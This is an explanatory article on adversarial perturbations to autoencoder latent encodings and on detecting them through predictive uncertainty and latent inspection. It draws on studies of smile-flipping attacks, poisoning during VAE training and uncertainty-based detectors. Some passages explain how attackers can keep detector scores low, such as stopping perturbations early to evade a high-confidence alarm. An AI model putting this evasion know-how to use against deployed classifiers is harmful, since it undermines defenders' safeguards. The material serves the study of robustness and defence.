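# Detecting adversarial changes to latent encodings with predictive uncertainty and latent inspection, and the limits set by small perturbations

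## What is a latent perturbation, and what would it mean to detect one?

A latent perturbation is a change to a latent encoding, the vector of internal values a neural network uses to represent an input. The network computes its output from that vector, so anyone who can change the vector can change the output. Detecting a latent perturbation means deciding, from the encoding or the output, whether someone has changed the encoding.

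Creswell, Bharath and Sengupta (2017), in *LatentPoison*, showed that an attacker who adds a fixed vector to the encodings of face photographs can add a smile to the decoded face or remove one. They ended by suggesting that the receiver could raise an alarm when the uncertainty of the prediction on the decoded image exceeds a threshold, or could inspect the encoding itself. They expected both defences to be harder when the attacker keeps the change to the encoding minimal under a norm, a measure of a vector's size. They tested neither defence experimentally, though they estimate in an appendix how often a simple inspection would succeed.

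### Encoder, decoder and classifier

Suppose a sender wants to transmit a colour photograph of a face, 64 pixels on each side, which makes 12,288 numbers. The sender passes it through an encoder, a neural network that turns the photograph into a much shorter vector of 200 numbers, called the latent encoding. The receiver passes this vector through a decoder, another network trained to rebuild photographs from encodings. Together, the encoder and decoder form an autoencoder. With these sizes, which Creswell and colleagues used, the channel carries about one sixtieth as many numbers as the photograph contains.

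A classifier is a network that assigns inputs to categories. In this example it takes the decoded face and outputs a number between 0 (not smiling) and 1 (smiling). Let x be the photograph, E the encoder, D the decoder and C the classifier. The encoding is z = E(x), the rebuilt photograph is D(z), and C(D(z)) should agree with the true label of x. A latent perturbation replaces z with z + Δz. The attack succeeds if C(D(z + Δz)) gives the other label.

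The receiver has no copy of the original photograph to compare with the rebuilt one, and people can seldom interpret the 200 numbers in the encoding. Any evidence of tampering therefore has to come from the encoding and what the decoder produces from it. The same problem arises in an ordinary image classifier, which has no decoder. Its earlier layers compute an encoding, and its last layers use that encoding to predict the category.

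### The variational autoencoder and its prior

To notice that an encoding is odd, the receiver needs to know what ordinary encodings look like. A plain autoencoder helps little, because it is trained only to reconstruct its input accurately, and its encodings may end up anywhere. Training a variational autoencoder (VAE) also pulls the encodings towards a prior, a distribution the designer chooses in advance. In the example VAE from *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013), the prior is a standard Gaussian, in which the elements are independent and each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

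For each photograph the encoder of a VAE outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every element. The encoding is a random draw, z = μ + σε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise. Training minimises

loss = reconstruction error + α · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

Here q(z|x) is the distribution of the encoding of photograph x, and p(z) is the prior. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and equals zero only when the two are identical. For Gaussians, each element contributes ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). An element with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 contributes nothing, and moving its mean to 2 raises its contribution to 2. But an element that has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every photograph carries no information about the photographs, and the decoder cannot rebuild a face from noise. Training for reconstruction therefore moves encodings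 apart, while reducing the divergence moves them closer together, and the weight α sets the balance.

If the balance is good, the encodings of many photographs cluster around zero with a spread of about one in each direction. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, describe this as a mapping between data with a complicated distribution and a latent space with a relatively simple one. An inspector could use that simplicity to spot altered encodings. An element with the value 6, for example, would be a clear anomaly, because a standard Gaussian yields a value that far from zero about twice in a billion draws.

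The match with the prior is only rough, however. The KL term acts on the distribution for each single photograph, whereas the inspector needs to know the mixture of encodings over all photographs. The average KL term equals the mismatch between the mixture and the prior, plus the information that the encodings carry about the photographs (Bauer and Mnih, 2018, *Resampled Priors for Variational Autoencoders*). Training pushes the sum down, but some mismatch usually remains. It includes "holes", regions where the prior puts many encodings and the encoder puts almost none.

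The size of the mismatch depends on α. *Learning Energy-based Variational Latent Prior for VAEs* (2025) explains that a very high α makes the mixture approximately match the prior but worsens reconstruction. Creswell and colleagues set α to 0.1. According to *Distribution Matching Variational AutoEncoder* (Ye, Pei and colleagues, 2025), developers of image generators that use a VAE for compression often choose a value near one millionth. At that value, the pull towards the prior is almost absent. Whether a test can reasonably assume Gaussian encodings may therefore depend on the VAE.

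### Two places to attack

Security researchers call their assumptions about an attacker a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides a threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For latent encodings, the most important capability is where the attacker can intervene.

Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, considered an attacker who alters the input but has no control over the bytes that pass from sender to receiver. In their example, the sender finds a picture of a kitten on a web page and wants to share it. The attacker has altered the picture so slightly that it still looks like a kitten, but the alteration changes its encoding, and the receiver's decoder turns that encoding into some other image, such as a request to send money to the attacker's bank account.

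In *LatentPoison*, the photograph is genuine and the encoder works correctly, but an attacker adds Δz to the encoding as it passes from sender to receiver. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, makes a similar distinction between attacks on pixels and attacks on a model's internal representations.

An attacker's reason for keeping a change small depends on where the attack happens. An attacker who alters the input image keeps the change small so that a person looking at it notices nothing. The resulting shift in the encoding may still be large, so a detector may be able to find it there. An attacker who alters the encoding in transit wants the decoded image to change visibly and keeps Δz small only to escape detection. This attacker can also write any vector, whereas an altered image can yield only vectors that the encoder produces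 for some image.

The cases also differ under conventional cryptography. If the sender attaches an authentication code to each encoding, the receiver can detect any alteration in transit, however small, unless the attacker has the key. The code can't detect the doctored kitten, because the sender computes the harmful encoding and authenticates it without knowing it is harmful. Statistical detectors are needed most where no such code protects the channel, or where the change is made before encoding.

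### The size of a shift

Three norms are in common use. The L1 norm sums the absolute values of a vector's elements, the L2 norm is its ordinary length, and the L-infinity norm is its largest absolute value. Take the shift Δz = (0.3, −0.4, 0, 1.2):

- L1: 0.3 + 0.4 + 0 + 1.2 = 1.9
- L2: √(0.09 + 0.16 + 0 + 1.44) = √1.69 = 1.3
- L-infinity: 1.2

Suppose these are the first four elements of a 200-element shift and the rest are zero. An attacker could spread the same L2 length evenly over all 200 elements.

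| Shift | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated in the four elements above | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| About 0.092 in each of 200 elements | 18.4 | 1.3 | 0.092 |

The two shifts are equally large under L2, but the spread-out shift is nearly ten times larger under L1 and thirteen times smaller under L-infinity. An inspector who checks one element at a time might notice a displacement of 1.2 but would be very unlikely to notice one of 0.092.

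A perturbation's norm is also hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the encodings. If the encodings follow a standard Gaussian in 200 dimensions, a typical one has an L2 length of about √200, or 14.1, so a shift of length 1.3 is about 9% of that length. In a model whose encodings have length 1, the same shift would be longer than the encoding itself.

Attackers can limit the size of a latent perturbation Δz in two ways. In a norm-bounded attack, they maximise the change in the output subject to a hard bound, ‖Δz‖ ≤ ε. Alternatively, they can add the norm as a penalty to the quantity they minimise. Creswell and colleagues used a penalty, minimising the classifier's error relative to the opposite label plus ‖Δz‖, with either the L1 or L2 norm. The penalty kept perturbations down in their experiments but did not guarantee a maximum size, because a larger perturbation still reduces the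 total if it lowers the error by more than it increases the norm.

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists well-known input attacks of both kinds. Projected gradient descent changes the input in steps, moving the result back into the allowed region after each one, while the Carlini–Wagner attack uses a penalty. Each kind suits a different measure of robustness, and Carlini and colleagues define both: the worst loss an attacker can cause within a given budget, and the average or median size of the smallest change that succeeds. A claim that a detector catches every attack up to size ε requires the budget measure. A defender can use the smallest successful change to measure how much extra distortion a detector forces on the attacker.

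### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

A detector computes a score for an input or an encoding and flags the case if the score passes a threshold. The score might be the distance of the encoding from the centre of the prior, or the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is high when they are spread over many categories. The detection rate is the share of attacked cases the detector flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of clean cases it flags.

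Suppose three clean encodings score 1, 2 and 4, and two attacked ones score 3 and 5. Flagging every score above 2.5 gives a detection rate of 100% and a false alarm rate of 33%. Raising the threshold to 4.5 removes the false alarm but misses one attack. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots detection rate against false alarm rate for every threshold, and Carlini and colleagues advise researchers to draw one for any defence that rejects inputs. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a random attacked case scores higher than a random clean one. The attacked case scores higher in five of the six pairs here, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation would give 1.

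A detector can have a high AUC and still be useless, because AUC averages over all thresholds, including those that raise too many false alarms to use in practice. Carlini and Wagner (2017) found a clear example in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* when they tested detectors trained on examples of attacks. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, catching 70% of the attacks meant flagging 40% of the clean images.

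Even a 1% false alarm rate is high when attacks are rare. Suppose a receiver handles a million encodings and an attacker has altered 100 of them. A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate flags 90 of the altered encodings and 9,999 of the 999,900 clean ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is genuine. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one clean encoding in 11,000. The detector with the 1% rate would look much better on a test set with equal numbers of clean and attacked cases, where about 99 in every 100 alarms would be genuine.

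NIST describes a similar case in practice, in which a commercial detector of phishing web pages sent the inputs it marked as uncertain to human analysts. Researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 such inputs, or about 2%.

### What the attacker knows

Researchers usually sort attackers into three levels by how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the architecture and parameters. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and see outputs. A grey-box attacker is in between and may, for instance, know the architecture but not the parameters. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) adds limits on the attacker's queries, computation and time, since a black-box attacker with a million queries is far more dangerous than one with ten.

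Kos and colleagues gave their attacker a copy of the VAE, whereas Creswell and colleagues describe their attacker as needing only the encodings and the output of a classifier. Success rates from such different settings can't be compared directly. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in physical systems, makes the same point about attacks in general.

Carlini and Wagner also grade attackers by how much they know about the detector. A zero-knowledge attacker targets only the model and does not know that a detector exists. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how it was trained, but does not have the trained detector. This attacker can train a substitute and find a change that defeats it, hoping that the same change also defeats the original. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector's parameters and searches for a change that fools the model while keeping the detector's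 score below the threshold. From here on, "detector-unaware" refers to the zero-knowledge attacker, and "detector-aware" refers to an attacker who knows the detector and tries to fool both it and the model.

The attacks on the kitten and the smile are detector-unaware because neither includes a detector in what it optimises. Carlini and colleagues regard success against such attackers as a bare minimum that in no way suggests resistance to others. They rely on Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works. A defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Random numbers newly drawn for each input meet these conditions, but the detector's design does not.

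## How can a small change to an encoding reverse the output?

A small change can reverse the output when it points in a direction to which the decoder and classifier are very sensitive. In the smile attack of Creswell and colleagues, a single vector Δz points in such a direction, so adding it to the encoding removes a smile and subtracting it produces one. Most earlier attacks needed a new perturbation for every input. In this attack, the attacker computes Δz once and then only needs to know whether each face is smiling to choose the sign.

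### Finding the vector

The faces came from CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 colour photographs of celebrities, each with a label y of 1 for smiling or 0 for not smiling. Creswell and colleagues kept 100 of them for testing. To find Δz they minimised

loss = BCE(1 − y, ỹ) + ‖Δz‖,

where ỹ is the classifier's output for the image decoded from the altered encoding, and the norm is either L1 or L2. BCE stands for binary cross-entropy. It equals −ln ỹ when the attacker wants the label 1, and −ln(1 − ỹ) when the attacker wants 0.

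Suppose the classifier outputs 0.9 for a smiling face. The attacker wants 0, so the first term is −ln 0.1, or 2.30. If a shift lowers the output to 0.05, the term falls to −ln 0.95, or 0.05, and the shift reduces the total loss as long as its norm is below 2.25. Lowering the output from 0.05 to 0.01 reduces the term by only another 0.04. The attacker therefore has a strong incentive to cross the boundary between the classes but little incentive to go far beyond it.

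Creswell and colleagues tried this in three situations. In the "independent" attack, the attacker computed Δz after the VAE had finished training. In the "poisoning" attack, the attacker computed Δz while the VAE was still training. The "poisoning+class" attack was the same, except that the VAE also learned to produce reconstructions that a classifier labels correctly. The researchers expected the independent attack to be the hardest, because a VAE trained without labels is less likely to encode smiles distinctly, but all three worked about equally well.

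The situations differ greatly in what the attacker must control, and in two of them the attacker takes part in training. Even the independent attack may need more than the encodings and classifier outputs that Creswell and colleagues list as its requirements, because the usual way to minimise such a loss is to follow its gradient back through the classifier and the decoder. An attacker without the parameters of both models would have to estimate the gradient from many queries or train substitute models.

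### Why one vector is enough

Creswell and colleagues attribute their success mainly to the near-linear structure of the latent space. A simple model shows why that would help. Suppose the classifier's output for a decoded face is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where the score s = w·z is a weighted sum of the 200 elements of the encoding, and a positive score means "smile". Adding Δz to the encoding then changes the score by w·Δz for every face.

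Suppose every weight in w is 0.1 and smiling faces score between 1 and 3. Lowering each of the encoding's 200 elements by 0.25 changes the score by 200 × 0.1 × (−0.25) = −5. All the smiling faces now score between −4 and −2, so the same vector has changed every score from positive to negative. If the encodings follow the standard Gaussian prior, each element has moved by a quarter of a standard deviation, and the shift's L2 length of 3.5 is a quarter of the length of a typical encoding.

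The direction of a shift matters far more than its length. A random shift of length 3.5 would typically change the score by only about 0.35, because its 200 contributions mostly cancel. Kos and colleagues found a similar effect when they attacked input images, where random noise of the same magnitude as their perturbations made no significant difference to the reconstructions.

In this model, the choice of norm also determines how the change is spread across elements. If one element has a weight of 1 and the others have weights of 0.1, the smallest change under L1 that moves the score by 5 shifts that element by 5 and leaves the rest alone. The smallest under L2 shifts it by 1.7 and each of the others by 0.17. Consistent with this, Creswell and colleagues found that the L1 penalty produced sparser vectors, with most of the change in a few elements, though this had no clear effect on the quality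 of the attack. They hoped that altering fewer elements would make detection less likely. But a shift of 5 in one element is easy to detect against a Gaussian prior, and by their own rough test against the prior, only some of the L2 attacks were likely to escape.

Creswell and colleagues cite interpolation as evidence that real latent spaces are like this. If one encodes photographs of two faces and decodes points along the straight line between the encodings, the images change smoothly from the first photograph to the second. When only one of the faces is smiling, that line runs from one class to the other. The better evidence is that a single vector worked on almost all of the faces, because smooth interpolation between two faces doesn't imply that the same change to the encoding works for other pairs.

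Their other experiment, which multiplied the encoding by a mask, z · (1 + Δz), fits this explanation. The mask can flip the signs of chosen elements, but this reverses the label only if the elements that encode a smile are positive for one class and negative for the other, which is a much stronger assumption than linearity. The mask worked less well than the added vector, and faces that the classifier had already labeled as smiling often came out smiling more.

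*Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) retested the multiplicative version on four two-class tabular datasets, using three kinds of classifier. The attack's success rate ranged from 3.8% to 85.8%, but never exceeded 11% on one small dataset that the VAE reconstructed poorly. The study also counted how many altered encodings lay unusually far from the training encodings, using a threshold meant to flag about 5% of clean ones. On records of phishing websites and electricity prices, this test flagged only 1.0% to 4.4% of the altered encodings, so it would have been no use there. On census records it flagged as many as 31.9%, although the article's text gives 6.3% as the maximum. The article's formula compares a distance with a threshold intended for the squared distance. If the code did the same, a correct test would have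 caught more.

### Confidence before and after the attack

Creswell and colleagues wanted tampered images to be indistinguishable from untampered ones by the classifier's confidence. They defined confidence as the classifier's output for smiling faces, and as one minus the output for unsmiling faces. Because the classifier was more confident about one class than the other, they compared each group of tampered images with untampered reconstructions of the class it was imitating. For example, they compared faces given a false smile with reconstructions of real smiles. These scores came from a different classifier than the one used to compute Δz, so the attack transfers between classifiers at least to some extent.

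The table gives their average confidences and the gaps between them.

| Penalty and variant | Real smile | False smile | Gap | Real "no smile" | False "no smile" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2, independent | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.19 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| L2, poisoning | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| L2, poisoning+class | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.11 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| L1, independent | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
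| L1, poisoning | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| L1, poisoning+class | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.07 |

The classifier was more confident about the tampered images in ten of the twelve comparisons and equally confident in the other two. An inspector who looked for unusually low confidence would therefore miss nearly all of these attacks and mostly flag clean images.

The averages also show that the attack rarely failed, although the paper gives no success rate. If the average confidence in the false label is 0.98, at most 4% of the faces can have a confidence below 0.5. For the lowest average, 0.91, the limit is 18%.

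Creswell and colleagues attribute the high confidence to the attacker optimising the classification score directly. Using a single vector probably also contributes, because it has to be long enough to flip the most broadly smiling face and so moves all the others well past the boundary. In the linear model above, scores between 1 and 3 moved to between −4 and −2. The middle score went from 2 to −3, which raised the confidence from 0.88 to 0.95.

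Since a large gap could give the attack away, the paper treats the attacks with the smallest gaps as the stealthiest. Its text identifies these as the attacks that turn "no smile" into "smile", but its tables show the opposite. The gap is smaller for removing a smile in five of the six experiments, and averages 0.06, against 0.14 for adding one. For the L1 penalty, the text singles out adding a smile in the poisoning attack, which has the largest gap in the table, while removing a smile in the same variant has a gap of zero. The most likely explanation is that the two directions were swapped, either in the text or in the table labels. With so few test images, a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between two gaps means little.

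The receiver can't use the 0.19 gap to look for suspiciously high confidence, because the confidence in the tables depends on the true label, which the receiver doesn't know. Suppose the classifier gives 0.99 to 80 of 100 smiling faces and 0.01 to the other 20. The average confidence, as the paper defines it, is 0.79. But to the receiver, all 100 verdicts look 99% certain, so a tampered image with 0.98 would not stand out. Errors of this kind probably account for part of the gap, since Creswell and colleagues point out that some faces labelled "smile" are not clearly smiling. Finding out how much would require the scores of individual images.

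Creswell and colleagues nevertheless end by suggesting either an alarm for uncertain predictions or inspection of the encoding. Their tables are already evidence against the simplest alarm, which would treat a classifier output near 0.5 as uncertain. The tables don't rule out better measures of uncertainty, such as disagreement among several classifiers, which the experiments did not include.

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space* (Lu and Chen, 2023) replaces the penalty with a hard limit on the shift. The attacker also changes encodings in transit, but tries to make the decoded image as different as possible from the correct one, or as close as possible to a chosen target. Lu and Chen encoded each digit in MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, as 10 numbers. With a limit of 1, the attacker could make the decoder produce almost entirely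 black images.

Whether that shift is small depends on the norm. Lu and Chen define the limit as a Euclidean (L2) distance, which would make the shift about a third of the length of a typical encoding in 10 dimensions. But the update rule they print moves every element by an equal step and then clips the result, as is usual for an L-infinity limit. Under L-infinity, a limit of 1 would permit a shift of length 3.2, which is the length of a typical encoding. A black image is also much easier to notice than a plausible face with the wrong expression.

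### Reaching the encoding through the input

An attacker who can alter only the photograph has to find a change to the pixels that produces the desired change in the encoding. Kos and colleagues compared three ways of doing this. All three minimise the size of the change to the image plus a second term, and they differ in that term:

- In the classifier attack, the attacker trains a classifier on encodings and alters the image until this classifier gives the wrong answer.
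- In the VAE-loss attack, the attacker makes the decoded image resemble the reconstruction of a chosen target image.
- In the latent attack, the attacker makes the encoding itself approach the target's encoding, minimising the distance ‖z_target − E(x*)‖, where x* is the altered image.

The attacks mainly targeted a VAE-GAN, a VAE whose decoder is also trained to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. On MNIST, the classifier attack reduced the classifier's accuracy from 98% to 0%, and every wrong answer was the one the attacker wanted. However, many of the decoded images did not look like the target digit. The classifier was sometimes confidently wrong about encodings far from those of the training data, and the decoder could not produce a plausible digit from such encodings.

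The latent attack did much better. When the target was zero, almost every altered digit decoded to a zero, with an average change of about a tenth of the brightness range per pixel. On photographs of house numbers, about 85 of 100 images decoded to convincing zeros, compared with about 5 of 100 for the VAE-loss attack. The changes were not always subtle. Of the twelve altered house numbers that Kos and colleagues show, two already look like zeros before encoding, and two more can be read either way.

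The classifier attack can leave the encoding in a region where clean data are rare, so someone inspecting encodings may be able to detect it. A successful latent attack moves the encoding close to that of a genuine image, or to the average encoding of a class. The better this attack works, the more ordinary the encoding looks. It still doesn't match the picture, but only someone who has the picture can see that.

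Other attacks push the encoding as far as possible from where it started. Kos and colleagues tried this without a limit on the distance and usually got no reasonable adversarial image. The attack makes more sense with a fixed limit on the change to the image, and *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration* (2025) includes that version as a baseline. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) uses it against systems that judge whether an image is AI-generated by how well an autoencoder reconstructs it. Its reasoning is that the encoding moves furthest by leaving the region of normal data, and that the decoder reconstructs badly outside that region. If that is right, this attack should be easier to detect from the encoding than one that imitates a target.

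### Using a generator to make the attack

In another family of attacks, the attacker changes an encoding in the latent space of their own image generator, decodes it, and submits the resulting picture to a separate classifier. *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models* (Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis, 2020) used such perturbations to measure the robustness of classifiers. It limited each perturbation by its likelihood as random noise, so that the decoded image stayed plausible, and found that the changes needed to fool a classifier were often perceptually small. Classifiers that resisted ordinary pixel attacks were no better at resisting these, but classifiers that were more accurate on clean images tended to be.

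Shukla and Banerjee (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Attacks in the Latent Space*, removed the norm limit on the perturbation and instead penalized visible differences between the original and adversarial images. They reached a 93% success rate on MNIST when aiming for a particular wrong digit. Training the classifier alongside the generator made this easier, because the classifier learned to give the generated images the wrong label. The original and adversarial images also formed well-separated groups in the classifier's internal features, so a detector that inspected those features could probably have told them apart.

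*Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) provides a stronger recent example. The researchers used the VAE of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, and adjusted a photograph's encoding to mislead one classifier whose parameters they had. They then tested the decoded picture on other classifiers. With ResNet-50 as the known classifier, the attack succeeded in 89.9% of cases on average across nine classifiers, including ResNet-50 itself. Passing the photographs through the VAE without an attack caused errors in only 10.2%. The attack's changes are smooth and follow the objects in the picture, and the researchers give this as the reason the changes survive defences that try to remove adversarial noise.

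The attack made fairly large changes to the pixels, however. Shaar and colleagues set a budget of 16/255 of the brightness range per pixel but enforced it only through a penalty. They report an average signal-to-noise ratio of 22.3 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 20/255, which means many images must have exceeded the budget. Eight participants judged only 19% of the attacked images to be unmodified, compared with 91.5% of the clean ones. The attacked classifier receives only the image, so a defender who wanted to inspect an encoding would have to use the classifier's internal values or encode the image again.

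## Can confidence and uncertainty reveal an attack?

Confidence and uncertainty can reveal some attacks, but an attack that makes the model confident in the wrong answer produces little uncertainty to detect. In Creswell and colleagues' smile experiments, the classifier was usually more confident about tampered faces than about real ones. Comparing several versions of a model may reveal more than the confidence of a single classifier, because a change that makes one version confident in the wrong answer may not have the same effect on another.

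### Measures of uncertainty

Suppose a defender runs a model T times on the same input, each time with slightly different parameters. Pass t gives class k the probability p_tk, and the average over all passes is p̄_k. Five scores are in common use:

- Top-class probability is the largest p̄_k. It is what people usually mean by a model's confidence.
- Predictive entropy is H(p̄) = −Σ_k p̄_k log p̄_k. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely.
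- Expected entropy is (1/T) Σ_t H(p_t), the average of the entropies of the individual passes.
- Mutual information is predictive entropy minus expected entropy. It measures how much the passes disagree.
- Variance is (1/T) Σ_t (p_tk − p̄_k)², averaged over the classes. It also measures disagreement.

Entropy computed with base-2 logarithms is in bits, and with two classes it lies between 0 and 1. The table gives the scores for three pairs of passes from a model that classifies cats and dogs.

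| Predictions in two passes | Top-class probability | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.99, 0.01) | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |

If two passes both give (0.5, 0.5) for cat and dog, the model consistently treats the two animals as equally likely, as it should if the picture is too blurred to tell. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which more training data would not remove. If one pass gives (1, 0) and the other gives (0, 1), the uncertainty is epistemic, because the training data did not determine how the model should classify such a picture. Predictive entropy is 1 bit in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them, but mutual information and variance can.

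Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, argued that this distinction matters for detecting attacks. They hypothesized that attacked images lie away from the model's natural training images, in regions where its parameters are poorly determined. Mutual information should then be high for attacked images and low for merely ambiguous ones, whereas a detector based on predictive entropy would also flag every ambiguous image. *Logit Disagreement* (2025) gives the same reason why predictive entropy is poor at detecting unfamiliar data when the familiar data are noisy, but adds that mutual information is promising rather than optimal for that task.

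Mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy, because it equals predictive entropy minus expected entropy, which is never negative. If the average prediction is (0.99, 0.01), predictive entropy is 0.08 bits, so mutual information is at most 0.08 bits however much the passes differ. An attack can therefore keep both scores low by making every pass confident in the same wrong class. Smith and Gal point out that attackers get this low entropy without trying, because raising the probability of the wrong class far enough lowers the entropy.

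Variance has the same limitation. Smith and Gal show that it is proportional to the first term in a series expansion of mutual information, which would explain why earlier detectors that used variance had worked. The first term can be a poor approximation. For two passes that output (0.99, 0.01) and (0.9, 0.1), it is 0.004, while the mutual information is 0.022 in the same natural-log units. But a detector only needs to rank inputs, and the two scores rank them similarly. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) reports rank correlations between 0.85 and 0.98 for mutual information and the standard deviation across passes, where 1 means identical rankings.

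### Where the different predictions come from

In a Bayesian neural network, the parameters have a probability distribution instead of fixed values. Training starts from a prior distribution and narrows it to a posterior, which gives high probability to parameters that explain the training data well. Each pass uses parameters drawn from the posterior. Computing the posterior exactly is infeasible for large networks, so researchers approximate it.

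Dropout, which sets randomly chosen units in the network to zero, is the approximation that needs the least compute. Developers often use it during training to prevent overfitting and switch it off afterwards. If they leave it on, each pass uses a different random subset of the network. An ensemble consists of several networks trained from different random starting points. It takes more compute to train, but its members can differ more than random subsets of one network do.

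An evidential network needs only one pass to estimate uncertainty. For each of K classes, it outputs an amount of evidence e_k ≥ 0. With α_k = e_k + 1 and S as the sum of the α_k, the predicted probability of class k is α_k/S and the uncertainty is u = K/S. The α values define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities, and mutual information can be calculated from it by formula.

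With two classes and no evidence, α is (1, 1), the prediction is (0.5, 0.5) and the uncertainty u is 1. With 49 units of evidence for each class, the prediction is still (0.5, 0.5), but u falls to 0.02 and mutual information falls from 0.28 bits to 0.007. The network can therefore distinguish a lack of evidence from evenly split evidence, as an ensemble can. But 98 units of evidence for the wrong class also give a u of 0.02, with a prediction of (0.99, 0.01), so an attacker who can make the network output false evidence also lowers its uncertainty.

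The evidence is also only an output that the network learned to produce in training, and it isn't based on a comparison between different models. *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (2025) notes that recent studies question whether such networks represent epistemic uncertainty at all.

### The cats-and-dogs experiment

Smith and Gal tested their argument on photographs of cats and dogs. They took a ResNet, a standard image classifier, pretrained on a large photograph collection, and replaced its last layer with a dropout layer and a new output layer. They averaged 20 passes per image. Only the new layers varied between passes, so every pass on an image started from the same encoding.

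The attackers did not target the detector. They limited the L-infinity norm of the changes to 5 or 10, presumably out of 255 brightness levels. The fast gradient method changes the image in one step, the basic iterative method takes many small steps, and the momentum iterative method also carries over part of the direction of earlier steps. The clean set included images with random noise, so a detector could not succeed just by detecting noise. The table gives the AUC of each score, treating higher uncertainty as more suspicious. The last column is one minus the AUC of entropy under dropout, which is the AUC of a detector that treats low entropy as suspicious.

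| Attack and size | Entropy, no dropout | Entropy, dropout | Mutual information, dropout | Low entropy, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative, 5 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Momentum iterative, 5 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Fast gradient, 5 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Basic iterative, 10 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Momentum iterative, 10 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Fast gradient, 10 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

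An AUC of 0.07 means that a randomly chosen attacked image had higher entropy than a randomly chosen clean one only 7% of the time, so the model was almost always more confident about the attacked image. With two classes, entropy depends only on the top-class probability, so using confidence instead would give the same result.

Attacked images had lower entropy but higher mutual information. This can happen when predictions are more certain overall but differ slightly more between passes. For example, if both passes on a clean image give (0.8, 0.2), the entropy is 0.72 bits and the mutual information is zero. If the passes on an attacked image give (0.99, 0.01) and (0.9, 0.1), the entropy is lower, at 0.31 bits, but the mutual information is 0.03 bits.

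Smith and Gal conclude that only mutual information gave a useful AUC. Its AUC of 0.73 is still weak, since a random clean image scores as more suspicious than a random attacked one 27% of the time. Against the fast gradient method, mutual information was no better than guessing when they counted only attacks that changed the label.

The basic iterative method with a limit of 5 changed the label of 90% of images with dropout and 76% without it. This is evidence against their claim that dropout networks are harder to attack than ordinary ones. The dropout model was also less accurate on clean images, which may explain part of the difference.

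### Would flagging high confidence help?

A detector that flagged low entropy would have worked much better than mutual information against these particular iterative attacks, with an AUC between 0.93 and 0.95. The defender could have used it in practice because entropy, unlike the average confidences that Creswell and colleagues reported, does not depend on the true label.

Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, found the same reversal on CIFAR-10. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the prediction and escaped detection. At the threshold where the success rate equalled the false alarm rate, both were above 90% for iterative attacks on an ordinary network and on a dropout network. The detector therefore flagged more than 90% of clean images and missed more than 90% of attacked ones. Reversing the rule would have caught over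 90% of attacks with under 10% false alarms. The dropout network's score was mutual information, which had worked modestly on cats and dogs but here was usually lower for attacked images than for clean ones.

However, a reversed detector is easy to evade. It works because the attacks continue well after the label has changed, so an attacker can stop sooner. If clean images usually have a top-class probability between 0.8 and 0.95, the attacker can aim for 0.9, which may need a smaller perturbation. The detector would also raise false alarms for the clearest genuine photographs, and high confidence would not stand out on a dataset where the model is almost certain about most clean images.

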